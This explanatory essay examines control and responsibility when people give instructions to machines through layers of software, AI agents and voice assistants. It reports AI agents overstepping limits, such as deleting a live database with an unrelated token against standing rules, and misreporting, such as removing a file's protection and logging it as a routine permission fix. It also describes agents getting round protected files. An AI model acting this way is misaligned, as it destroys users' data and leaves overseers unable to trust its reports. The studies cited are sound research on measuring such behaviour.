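# Indirect instructions to machines: who controls the action and who answers for it

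## What lies between an instruction and a machine's action?

An indirect instruction to a machine takes effect through some intermediate step. A person who presses delete acts on a file more or less directly, but one who tells a voice assistant to clear out old files, sets up a weekly clean-up, or asks an AI system to look after the disk leaves part of the work to software, and sometimes part of the judgement too. Engineers study such arrangements as automation, which the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes as technology that performs a task or subtask on a user's behalf.

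People have long disagreed about how much work to hand over to machines. The same chapter describes a 1997 debate between two computer scientists, Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman. Maes favoured software agents that would learn a user's habits and do work without being asked. Shneiderman preferred tools that people operate themselves, because users can then predict what will happen and feel in charge. He also warned against confusing human responsibilities with those of machines.

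An indirect instruction raises the questions of how much control the person who gave it keeps and who answers for the result. Control here means the ability to specify, foresee, observe, and stop or reverse an action. The instructor is the person whose instruction starts the chain of events, whether a product or law calls them a user, operator or principal.

### One task, six ways of giving it

An instructor can clear old files from a computer in several ways. She can select a file and press delete. She can say "delete the old backups" to an assistant, which has to turn the sound into words and the words into a list of files. Or she can write a fixed rule, such as "every Sunday night, delete all files older than 90 days." This rule is a scheduled task, an instruction that the computer stores and carries out later or repeatedly, usually while the instructor is away.

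She can also keep the weekly schedule but loosen the wording to "keep storage tidy". That is a loosely specified task, one that names a goal but leaves the means, limits or exceptions open. Or she can give an AI agent a standing goal, such as never letting the disk fill up. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and takes actions using tools (programs that let it read files, run commands or browse the web). With a standing goal, the agent also decides when to act. It may then hand the work to another agent that specialises in backups. This creates a delegation chain, the sequence of people and systems that the task passes through before anything happens to a file.

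The word "indirection" covers at least four separate things, so these six can't be put in a single order of distance from the instructor. The fixed 90-day rule runs days later and with nobody watching, but it leaves the software less to decide than the spoken request does.

### Layers, discretion, delay and parties

A layer is any step between the instruction and the action that translates, interprets, stores or passes on the instruction. Discretion is the set of choices a layer makes that the instruction did not settle. Delay is the time between the instruction and the action. The parties are the people and firms that contribute to the result. They include the developer, who builds a system, and the deployer, who puts it to use under their own authority.

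| Way of giving the task | Layers on top of the ordinary delete command | Discretion | Delay | Parties besides the instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing delete | None | None | None | Maker of the operating system |
| Saying "delete the old backups" | Speech recognition and interpretation | Some: which files count | Seconds | Also the assistant's maker |
| Weekly rule, files older than 90 days | A scheduler | None | Up to a week, then repeating | Maker of the operating system |
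| Weekly task, "keep storage tidy" | A scheduler and an interpreting program | Wide: what to remove, what to spare | Up to a week, then repeating | Also the interpreting program's maker |
| AI agent with a standing goal | One agent | Wide, including when to act | Open-ended | Also the agent's developer, perhaps a deployer |
| Agent that hands the work to another agent | Two agents | Wide, and split between them | Open-ended | Perhaps a second developer and deployer |

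Layers and discretion are the easiest pair to confuse. Suppose the instructor types a command to delete one named file. On a typical Linux machine, the terminal window passes her characters to the shell, a program that splits the line into a command and a file name and starts the deletion program. The deletion program sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether this user may delete this file. The file system removes the file's entry from its directory and marks the space as free. A driver translates the change into instructions for the disk, and the disk's controller writes it. These seven layers are the work of several groups of programmers, but none of the layers determines which file is deleted. The controller may choose where and when to write, which is a kind of discretion, but its choice doesn't affect anything the instructor cares about.

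An AI agent with the goal "keep storage tidy" adds an eighth layer to that stack and may well issue the same command. But the agent decides what "tidy" means, which folders it covers, whether two similar files are duplicates, whether to compress or delete, and whether to ask first. Adding this one layer expands discretion from practically nothing to almost everything that matters to the owner of the files.

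The count also depends on how an engineer divides the machine, since they could split the kernel into a dozen parts or treat the whole machine as one. Discretion has a firmer test, which is whether two working programs could both follow the instruction faithfully and delete different files. They clearly could if told to "keep storage tidy", but not under the 90-day rule, provided the rule specifies whether a file's age runs from its creation or its last change. Someone has to decide that, and under a fixed rule they decide it in advance.

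The number of firms involved in an agent also varies independently of the agent's freedom of action, so an outsider cannot tell from that freedom whether the agent has one firm behind it or three. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, describes how differently firms divide the work. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which the agent runs. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, takes only its models from OpenAI. HubSpot coordinates the steps, and the business customer fills in the templates that shape the agent. Neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or can see what the other contributes.

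Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a news report from August 2026, describes a clean-up that went wrong. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, was annoyed that AI agents kept leaving junk in a temporary folder. He asked Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, to write a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and clear it afterwards. The model suggested code to detect agents that were still running, so that the script would not delete files in use, but Guillemot told it that the result was far too complicated. Without being asked, the model then started a new copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's safety software flagged the script as risky and downgraded the job to another model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8. The safety test that followed wiped 700 gigabytes, including a week's work.

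That account involves one person, one AI firm and no schedule. The machine used discretion when it decided to run a test that nobody had requested, and one layer, the model, changed during the task without the instructor choosing it. Tom's Hardware says only that the change of model may have contributed to what happened.

### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers usually reduce all this to a single number. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, they proposed their levels to counter the view, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers. The wording now in general use comes from a 2000 paper that Sheridan wrote with Raja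 Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Applied to the old files, the scale reads as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Shows every option for every file |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one, such as deleting last year's backups |
| 5 | Deletes them if the person approves |
| 6 | Deletes them unless the person objects within a set time |
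| 7 | Deletes them, then tells the person |
| 8 | Deletes them and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Deletes them and tells the person only if the software so determines |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Even the lowest levels of the original scale involved a machine. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) explains that at these levels a human does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. Pressing delete fits this description. Up to level 6, the levels differ in who selects the action and whether a person can block it. From level 7 to level 9, the computer deletes the files regardless, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

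Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A clean-up program might list every file and its date (gathering), work out which ones nobody has opened for a year (analysis), choose which of those to remove (decision) and remove them (action). For Hornbæk and colleagues, the important difference is between analysis and decision. Analysis is inference, whereas a system that decides must build in assumptions, stated or not, about costs and values. The disk records show whether a file has been opened in the past year, but choosing to remove it rests on the assumption that nobody would miss it. An instruction such as "keep storage tidy" leaves that assumption to the software.

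Shneiderman returned to the argument in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension. He separates the degree of automation from the degree of human control and says designers should aim for high levels of both. File deletion is a small example of how both are possible. A program that moves old files to a recovery folder for 30 days can run without human attention, and the instructor can still undo everything it did last week.

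The newer scale is for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. As an operator, the instructor plans the clean-up herself and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to find large files. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, takes some folders herself and can take over the rest at any time. As a consultant, she answers questions about what she still needs and can ask for changes, but she may have no means of taking over directly. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it cannot resolve a problem or needs her agreement to a consequential step, such as erasing a backup drive. As an observer, she can only read the log and use an emergency off-switch.

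These labels describe the human. This can confuse readers who know the scale that Meredith Morris and colleagues published in 2023, in which the "consultant" is the AI.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, which is how well the agent performs. For example, developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

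To show this, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools, computer and request at every level, and describe how its behaviour changes. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Before writing up its findings, the agent may ask a user who is a consultant what sort of report she wants. If she is an approver, it picks a format and asks her to confirm it. If she is an observer, it produces the report without asking her. This thought experiment shows that identical technology can operate at different levels, but it gives no evidence of how developers choose between them in practice.

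Morris and colleagues see a closer link between capability and autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, they hold that higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI grows more capable and more general. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because capability limits the autonomy a sensible developer would grant but leaves the developer a choice below that limit. For example, when Staufer and colleagues applied the five roles to their 30 products, they found that a single product could range from the operator level in ordinary chat to somewhere between consultant and observer in its "deep research" mode. They worked from public documents and did not test the agents, and Feng is an author of both papers, so their study is more an application of the scheme than an independent check on it.

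The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy is less tidy than the definition. They suggest running an agent on a set of tasks with no user, rating it at the observer level if it succeeds, and otherwise adding human help in stages until it does. An agent that never asks its user anything and fails would therefore receive a lower autonomy rating than an equally silent agent that succeeds, so the rating again depends on capability. The underlying claim still holds, and it bears directly on responsibility because if a developer could have made the agent ask before deleting and chose not to, somebody can be asked to justify that decision.

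### What the scales leave out

Both scales measure how far a person takes part, but neither measures the machine's discretion. The fixed 90-day rule deletes files without asking, so it belongs at level 7 or above on the older scale. The newer scale covers only AI agents, but on its terms the instructor would be an observer. An agent that decides how to interpret "keep storage tidy" and asks no questions gets the same ratings, even though it has hundreds of choices to make and the rule has none.

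Feng and colleagues cover part of this with a separate notion of agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows with the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the single number with a profile on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The omission from the levels matters once organisations attach rules to them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous governance at higher ones. A company using it would also want to know how much each agent gets to decide.

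Both scales also leave out the delay between an instruction and the action. The only time either scale includes is the limit on the veto at level 6, which is how long the person has to object. An approver who agreed to a deletion a minute ago therefore has the same role as one who agreed to it in January.

Feng and colleagues only partly address chains of agents. They define a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services, human or AI, so an agent that passes the clean-up to a second agent becomes the second agent's user. Each link in the chain then has its own level. The first agent might approve every deletion the second one proposes while the human merely observes the first, and no rating describes the whole chain from the human's position.

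### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the weekly "keep storage tidy" task deletes the only copy of a client's accounts. Asking who is responsible could mean any of four things.

Causal responsibility depends on what brought about the loss. The person who gave the instruction bears some, because without it the accounts would still exist. The colleague who saved the accounts in a folder for temporary files also bears some.

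A person is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. For example, the person who gave the instruction is to blame if she knew that the folder held client records and did not bother to exclude it.

Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not one is to blame. For example, if a file is lost, the person who manages the office's computers must tell the client what happened and try to recover it, however careful she was.

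Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. For example, her employer may have to reimburse the client for reconstructing the accounts.

The four can fall on different people, and some on nobody. The employer may owe money for a loss that no individual could have foreseen. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it. A payment from the employer would compensate the client but would not close such a gap.

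## How does each added layer reduce control over the outcome?

A layer reduces the instructor's control when it passes on something other than what she meant or hides from her what is happening. Many layers do neither. The kernel and the disk driver, for example, almost always pass on a delete command unchanged, so they don't reduce her control. When a layer does reduce it, the reason is usually that the layer mistranslates her instruction, fills in gaps or loses context.

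In a translation error, a layer changes the content of an instruction while converting it to another form. Speech software might turn "older than fifty days" into "older than fifteen days". In gap-filling, a layer uses discretion, as when software classifies a folder as clutter because nobody has opened it lately. Context is lost when a fact the instructor knows, such as that a client's accounts exist in only one place, never reaches the layer that needs it.

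### Following one instruction down the chain

Suppose the instructor tells an AI agent to "clear out the old backups, but leave the client work alone", and the agent hands the job to a second agent that specialises in backups.

The instructor first loses some of her ability to specify the outcome. By "old" she means more than a year, and by "client work" she means two folders, one of which has a misleading name. The first agent has neither piece of information. It interprets "old" as 90 days, finds only one of the folders, and writes a new instruction for the second agent: delete all backups older than 90 days, except those in that folder. She does not read this instruction. The second agent follows it exactly and deletes client records without making a mistake of its own.

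She also finds it harder to foresee the result. Under the fixed 90-day rule, she could have listed every file in advance. Here she would have to predict how two agents will interpret her words, and the same words may lead to different choices on another day. She would also need to know what the agents can access. If the first agent has the password to the office's shared drive, "the old backups" may include those of six colleagues, and she may have forgotten that the agent has the password.

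The person who gave the instruction learns what happened through reports that pass back up the same layers, with the same risks. The second agent may list 212 file names, which the first shortens to "storage cleared". Even a full log can be misleading. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a simulated coding session in which GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, encountered a file deliberately protected against changes. The model removed the protection and described the step as restoring a permission, which anyone skimming the log would have taken for a routine repair.

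To stop the deletion, she has to notice it in time, and her order has to reach the agent doing the deleting. Cancelling the first agent may not stop a job it has already handed over. Whether she can reverse the deletion depends on the last layer, the storage system, since some systems keep deleted files for a while and others erase them at once. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. If the task runs weeks later, circumstances may also have changed since she gave the instruction.

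A strong part of control can make up for a weak one. For example, the 30-day recovery folder can make up for a vague instruction if she looks in it in time.

### The chance that an intention survives

A simple model shows how small losses compound. Suppose an instruction passes through n layers, each of which preserves the instructor's intent with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them preserve it is then pⁿ. If p is 0.95 and there are five layers, this is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the chain fails almost one time in four.

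Checks help a great deal under these assumptions. If a check at each layer catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per layer falls from 5% to 1%. With p at 0.99, the probability that all five layers preserve the intent is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

These numbers are only illustrations, and giving every layer the same p hides the most important difference between them. When the layers differ, their separate probabilities are multiplied, and for fixed software each is close to 1. If each of the seven layers beneath a typed delete command failed once in a million times, together they would preserve the command with probability 0.999993. An agent that interprets "tidy" as its owner would in seven cases out of ten has a probability of 0.7 by itself, which is worse than five layers at 0.95. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to control unless one also knows how much each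 layer has to decide.

Real errors are not independent either. Two agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same phrase in the same way, and Zhu and Cai name correlated failure as a drawback of multi-agent systems. When errors have common causes, the calculations above underestimate the reliability of long chains and overestimate the benefit of checks. If all five layers failed on exactly the same instructions, the chain would succeed 95% of the time instead of 77%. But a checker that misread the same instructions as the layer it checks would catch none of its errors, and p would stay at 0.95.

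The model also treats layers as independent, but a later layer can repair an earlier error, as when an agent finds no file with the name that the speech software produced and asks what the instructor meant. An error can also cause more errors if the agent picks the nearest match and builds the rest of its plan on it. The model also gives every failure the same weight, whether the chain loses a temporary file or the only copy of a client's accounts.

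### How often agents guess

The probability p depends on the instruction as well as on the layer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing the wording of a task and keeping everything else the same. The study used 69 tasks like those engineers perform on running systems, such as restarting a service or deleting an abandoned branch from a code repository, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

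Vagueness about the target reduced success the most. In runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and no more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named a unique target, but only 8.6% of the time when the instruction was vaguest, with phrases like "the old one". In those vaguest cases, it hit a wrong target 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action reduced the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents went ahead, as they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones.

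If we use those success rates as p, a single layer can have a p of 0.68 or 0.09 depending on a few words. It would take about 48 layers, each with a p of 0.95, to reduce the overall chance of success to the lower figure. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because it leaves out the runs in which they asked a question instead of acting. The following table covers all runs.

| Program and model | Asked a question | Did the right thing and no more | Overstepped |
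|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

"Overstepped" means the agent changed a wrong target, went further than necessary, or both. Ji and colleagues' main figure for overstepping, 55.8% to 67.8%, counts only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked, and had the most successes and the most oversteps. The surrounding program also matters, since the same OpenAI model asked three times as often inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, as inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking, but they did not test this.

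The agents ran with all confirmation steps switched off, in simplified copies of real systems, and mostly on small models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often accidents happen at work. The difference between precise and vague targets is more reliable, because only the wording changed.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a request closer to "keep storage tidy". In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, but a third, whose name ends in "old", holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted it. Across 500 varied scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a program that tends to ask before continuing. The model was the same in both, so most of the difference must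 come from what the program around it allowed or encouraged.

Spelling out the limits of a task also helps, but Qu and colleagues' estimates of how much vary widely. In a pilot with 76 hand-picked scenarios, they removed the paragraph that told the agent what the user had authorised, and one model's rate of overstepping (GLM-4.6) rose from zero to 17.1%. In the larger set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, the effect for that model was 2.6 percentage points.

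Lim and Neo tested three newer models under more ordinary conditions. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had another AI play the user from that point. In one version, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but GPT-5.6 Terra still changed files in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. Some of these edits touched only comments or notes. In another version, a file was protected against changes, and the models often treated the protection as an obstacle to get past. A written project rule against editing such files stopped two of the models completely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes got round the protection. Severe overreach was rare, though, and about seven in ten of the 900 simulated sessions received the lowest possible score for it.

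### What asking achieves

When a model asks a question instead of filling a gap itself, the instructor gets to make the choice, so asking should undo the harm of gap-filling. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real software problem reports, each detailed enough for an expert to solve the problem. They had GPT-4o reduce each report to a short summary and gave the summaries to six models. Another copy of GPT-4o, with access to the full report, played the user and answered the models' questions.

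When the prompt did not invite questions, the models almost never produced any. When it allowed questions about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still produced none for 44% of the summaries, Claude Haiku 3.5 for 97%, and Qwen 3 Coder for all of them. A stronger prompt, which described questions as critical to success, reduced Sonnet 4's figure to 18% and left Qwen's at 100%. Under the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 produced questions for nearly every summary, but also for 93% of the full reports, which needed none, so its questions did not show that it had detected missing information.

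Vijayvargiya and colleagues then required the models to ask questions. Every model solved more problems than it had from the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The better models asked better questions. Sonnet 4 searched the code first, asked only about what it could not find there, and learned about as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The gains in real use may be smaller, because the summaries left out more technical detail than people's own vague reports usually do, and real users can lose patience, unlike the simulated ones.

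Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models a harder test of 100 tasks, modelled on real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Each model questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. Because the prompt told the models to ask questions, the study measured how well they asked, not whether they would ask unprompted. GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 jobs. The weakest model did so in 39.

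Li and colleagues also quizzed each model on the client's requirements, in a separate run so that the model could not pick up hints from the quiz. The models that scored higher on the quiz also built more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. Good questions may lead to good results, but a generally stronger model would also do better on both. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz but failed a third of the jobs, partly because one failed test was enough to fail a job.

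Asking also assumes that the instructor knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a module that retries payments. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the new module would charge customers twice. The owner cannot mention this because she has not noticed it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions lacked requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

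They then built 64 tasks in which the user does not know some of the requirements but the agent can discover them. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one. The models had four attempts at each task, and a simulated user complained about whatever had gone wrong, but this did not close the gap. Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project raised scores by 16 to 34 points compared with prompting them to carry it out literally.

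This last result complicates the case against discretion. A layer that only follows orders will build the module that charges customers twice, whereas one with some freedom may find out what the owner needs. Reading the payment records risks very little, but deleting something because of what they seem to show can risk a great deal. An instructor could therefore give an agent wide discretion to investigate and much less to act.

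### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding program, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes before customers see them. The live service, called the production environment, ran on the servers of the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident that followed to 24 April.

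In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says that the agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. This required a token, a string that programs use as a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send it instructions, and deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds.

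| Step | What Crane had instructed | What the systems permitted | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the credential problem | A routine task in staging | Stopping to ask, or carrying on | To solve the problem alone |
| Getting access | Nothing | Reading files unrelated to the task | To look for a token and use the one it found |
| Deleting the volume | No deletion; standing rules against guessing and against destructive commands | Any operation on the account, with that token | To delete without checking which environment the volume served |
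| Making the deletion final | Nothing | Immediate deletion through the API, with no confirmation | To use the API; the dashboard, Railway's website for customers, would have held the volume for 48 hours |

The written rules were less complete than they look. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The rule's purpose clearly covered the deletion, but the agent had to infer that too.

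Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presents the reply as a confession. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it need not match whatever led to the command. The command itself is much better evidence, and both companies agree on it.

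In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side, which is that the API carried out the command just as it would have for a person or a script with the same token. In the model's terms, this fixed layer had a p close to 1 because it preserved the command it received, but that command had already departed from what Crane wanted. A longer chain of such layers would have deleted the database just as reliably.

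The two accounts differ over the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but Railway's token creation process did not make clear which one to choose, and the easiest path produced one with access to the whole account. Crane also believed that the backups had been lost with the volume, and he restored the service from a three-month-old copy. Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere and later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

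Railway's documentation had stated that deletion through the API was permanent. A Railway employee quotes that warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, and explains that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Crane could in principle have foreseen this part of the outcome, but he had no particular reason to check the documentation because he did not know that a token for web domains could delete anything.

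Other reports of large deletions have followed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an alleged loss of 48,000 files in 103 seconds. News stories cannot show how common such behaviour is. Lim and Neo's simulations give a better idea, because one of them resembles the PocketOS case. In that simulation, the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's credential is stored in a nearby file. Each of the three models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In some of the other sessions the agent never found it, so the rate among agents that do find one is probably higher.

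Several changes would have saved the PocketOS database without removing any layers. If the token had worked only for web domains, the command would have failed whatever the agent chose. If Railway's API had already had the 48-hour delay it has now, the agent could still have deleted the volume, but Crane could have restored it at once. And if the agent had asked about the credential, Crane could have decided himself whether it should be used.

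## Who is responsible for an action set off by a spoken command?

Nobody doubted that Crane had set the PocketOS agent to work. But a voice assistant may use someone's account and payment card when that person has given no instruction. A smart speaker responds to anyone within range, including children, visitors and people on television, and it sometimes activates when nobody has addressed it.

### From sound to action

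Suppose someone says "Alexa, order more coffee" to an Amazon Echo. The device first has to detect "Alexa", the wake word that activates it. Software then transcribes the rest, infers what the person probably wants, fills in any missing details, and places the order.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | A conversation or broadcast activates the device | Mainly the maker, who sets how close a match must be; the account holder can mute the microphone |
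| Transcription | "Coffee" becomes "toffee" | The maker; also the person speaking, if the device repeats the order |
| Guess at the intent | The software buys coffee that the person only wanted on a shopping list | The maker; also the person speaking, with clearer words |
| Missing details | The wrong brand, quantity, address or card | The maker, by having the software ask; the account holder, by checking the default settings |
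| Execution | The order goes through with no confirmation | The maker, through its default settings; the account holder, by requiring a code |

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained full access to the software on an early Echo and worked out how the first step operates. The software gives each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.57, the device lights up and sends audio to Amazon. The threshold falls to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call. A more powerful program on Amazon's servers then checks the audio, and if it finds no wake word, the transmission ends within a second or two. These figures come from software dated October 2019, and Amazon may have changed them since.

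The later steps involve more discretion. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gives the example of Alexa treating a request for the weather in Austin as one for Boston. Alexa also has add-ons called skills, usually made by other companies. If a request doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send it to several and launch the one it considers most suitable. The speaker can therefore bring in a company she has never heard of. For purchases, Alexa uses the account's default payment and delivery settings.

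Unlike a transcription error, which distorts a real instruction, a false activation can create an instruction that nobody gave. The later layers then have no intention to preserve, however well they work. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper by Samsung researchers, points out that television dialogue can produce a valid transcript that contains no sign the activation was a mistake.

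### How often devices activate by accident

The best-known measurements come from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to a group of smart speakers, twice in the United States in November 2019 and twice in Britain in January 2020. They used a camera to record when each device lit up, and searched the subtitles for the wake word.

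The highest rate was 0.95 accidental activations per hour, by one Echo Dot during one show. Over all 12 shows, the worst device in the American test, Harman Kardon's Invoke, had 54 distinct accidental activations. Dubois and colleagues counted an activation once even if it occurred in both rounds, so the Invoke's true rate was between one every five hours and one every two and a half hours of continuous dialogue. A widely quoted range of 1.5 to 19 activations a day comes from the team's preliminary findings, which they replaced after improving their analysis.

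Most of these activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays, so an owner could hardly learn which sounds to avoid. *Voice assistants very prone to accidentally waking up* (2020) describes a late 2018 survey in which nearly half of smart speaker owners reported activating their device by accident at least once a week.

Schönherr and colleagues played 13 day-long English recordings to 11 devices and found that accidental activations varied widely by maker, with 99 for "Alexa", 16 for Google's device and 8 for Apple's. Microsoft's Cortana had 197, but a check on Microsoft's servers rejected all but 8. For some other wake words, the equivalent check missed about half of the accidental activations. The choice of wake word also matters. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) explains that "Anne" would be a poor wake word because it sounds like "and".

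Newer work from Samsung shows that when a maker blocks more accidental activations, it also blocks more genuine requests. Saraswat and colleagues used 3,667 recordings from a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were accidental activations. (That share describes their test set, not the rate in households.) They had a language model estimate whether each activation was accidental and block it if the model's confidence reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model blocked 55% of the accidental activations and 21% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. At 0.90, it blocked 25% of the accidental activations and 11% of those requests.

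A second version was also trained on users' reactions, such as saying "stop". At a threshold of 0.90, it caught 41% of the accidents and blocked 6.5% of the genuine requests, although the test included some of the cases it had been trained on. Better software makes the trade-off less severe, but the company still has to choose a threshold.

### What language models have changed

Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, runs on large language models. When a customer joins, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, allowing further requests without the wake word. The software must then determine from the conversation whether a remark is meant for it. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) did this by giving a language model the previous request as context. This reduced false alarms by 20% to 40%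 when the software was set to reject a tenth of genuine follow-ups. Another team with members at Apple, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024), explored dropping the wake word altogether.

The possible consequences of a mistake have also grown. Wilmot (2026) reports in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Alexa+ can book travel through an Echo. Sood (2026) reports in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* that a related assistant in Amazon's shopping app and on its website now handles more than 100 tasks, including changes to subscriptions and delivery instructions.

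Language models may make accidental activations rarer but more expensive. They can help detect that a request came from the television, but the same kind of model can also carry out requests that leave more to choose. An order for coffee leaves the software to choose a brand and a quantity, while a request for a weekend in Spain may leave it to choose the dates, flights, hotel and price, and each choice limits the next.

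### When the person speaking is not the owner

In early January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had asked her family's Echo for a dollhouse. The Echo ordered a dollhouse for about $160 and several pounds of cookies. When a television station in San Diego covered the story, a presenter repeated a version of the girl's request on air. Viewers then complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses.

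In April 2017, Burger King ran an advertisement in which an actor said Google's wake phrase and asked what a Whopper was. Google Home devices in viewers' homes read out the Wikipedia entry for the burger. Google blocked the response within hours.

The girl wanted a dollhouse and got one, so the software had understood her well enough. The failure was in the permissions, because nothing stopped a six-year-old from spending her parents' money. The presenter was not trying to command any device and had little reason to expect to activate one. Burger King, by contrast, set out to activate other people's devices, so it is the easiest of the three to blame, even though its advertisement caused no purchases.

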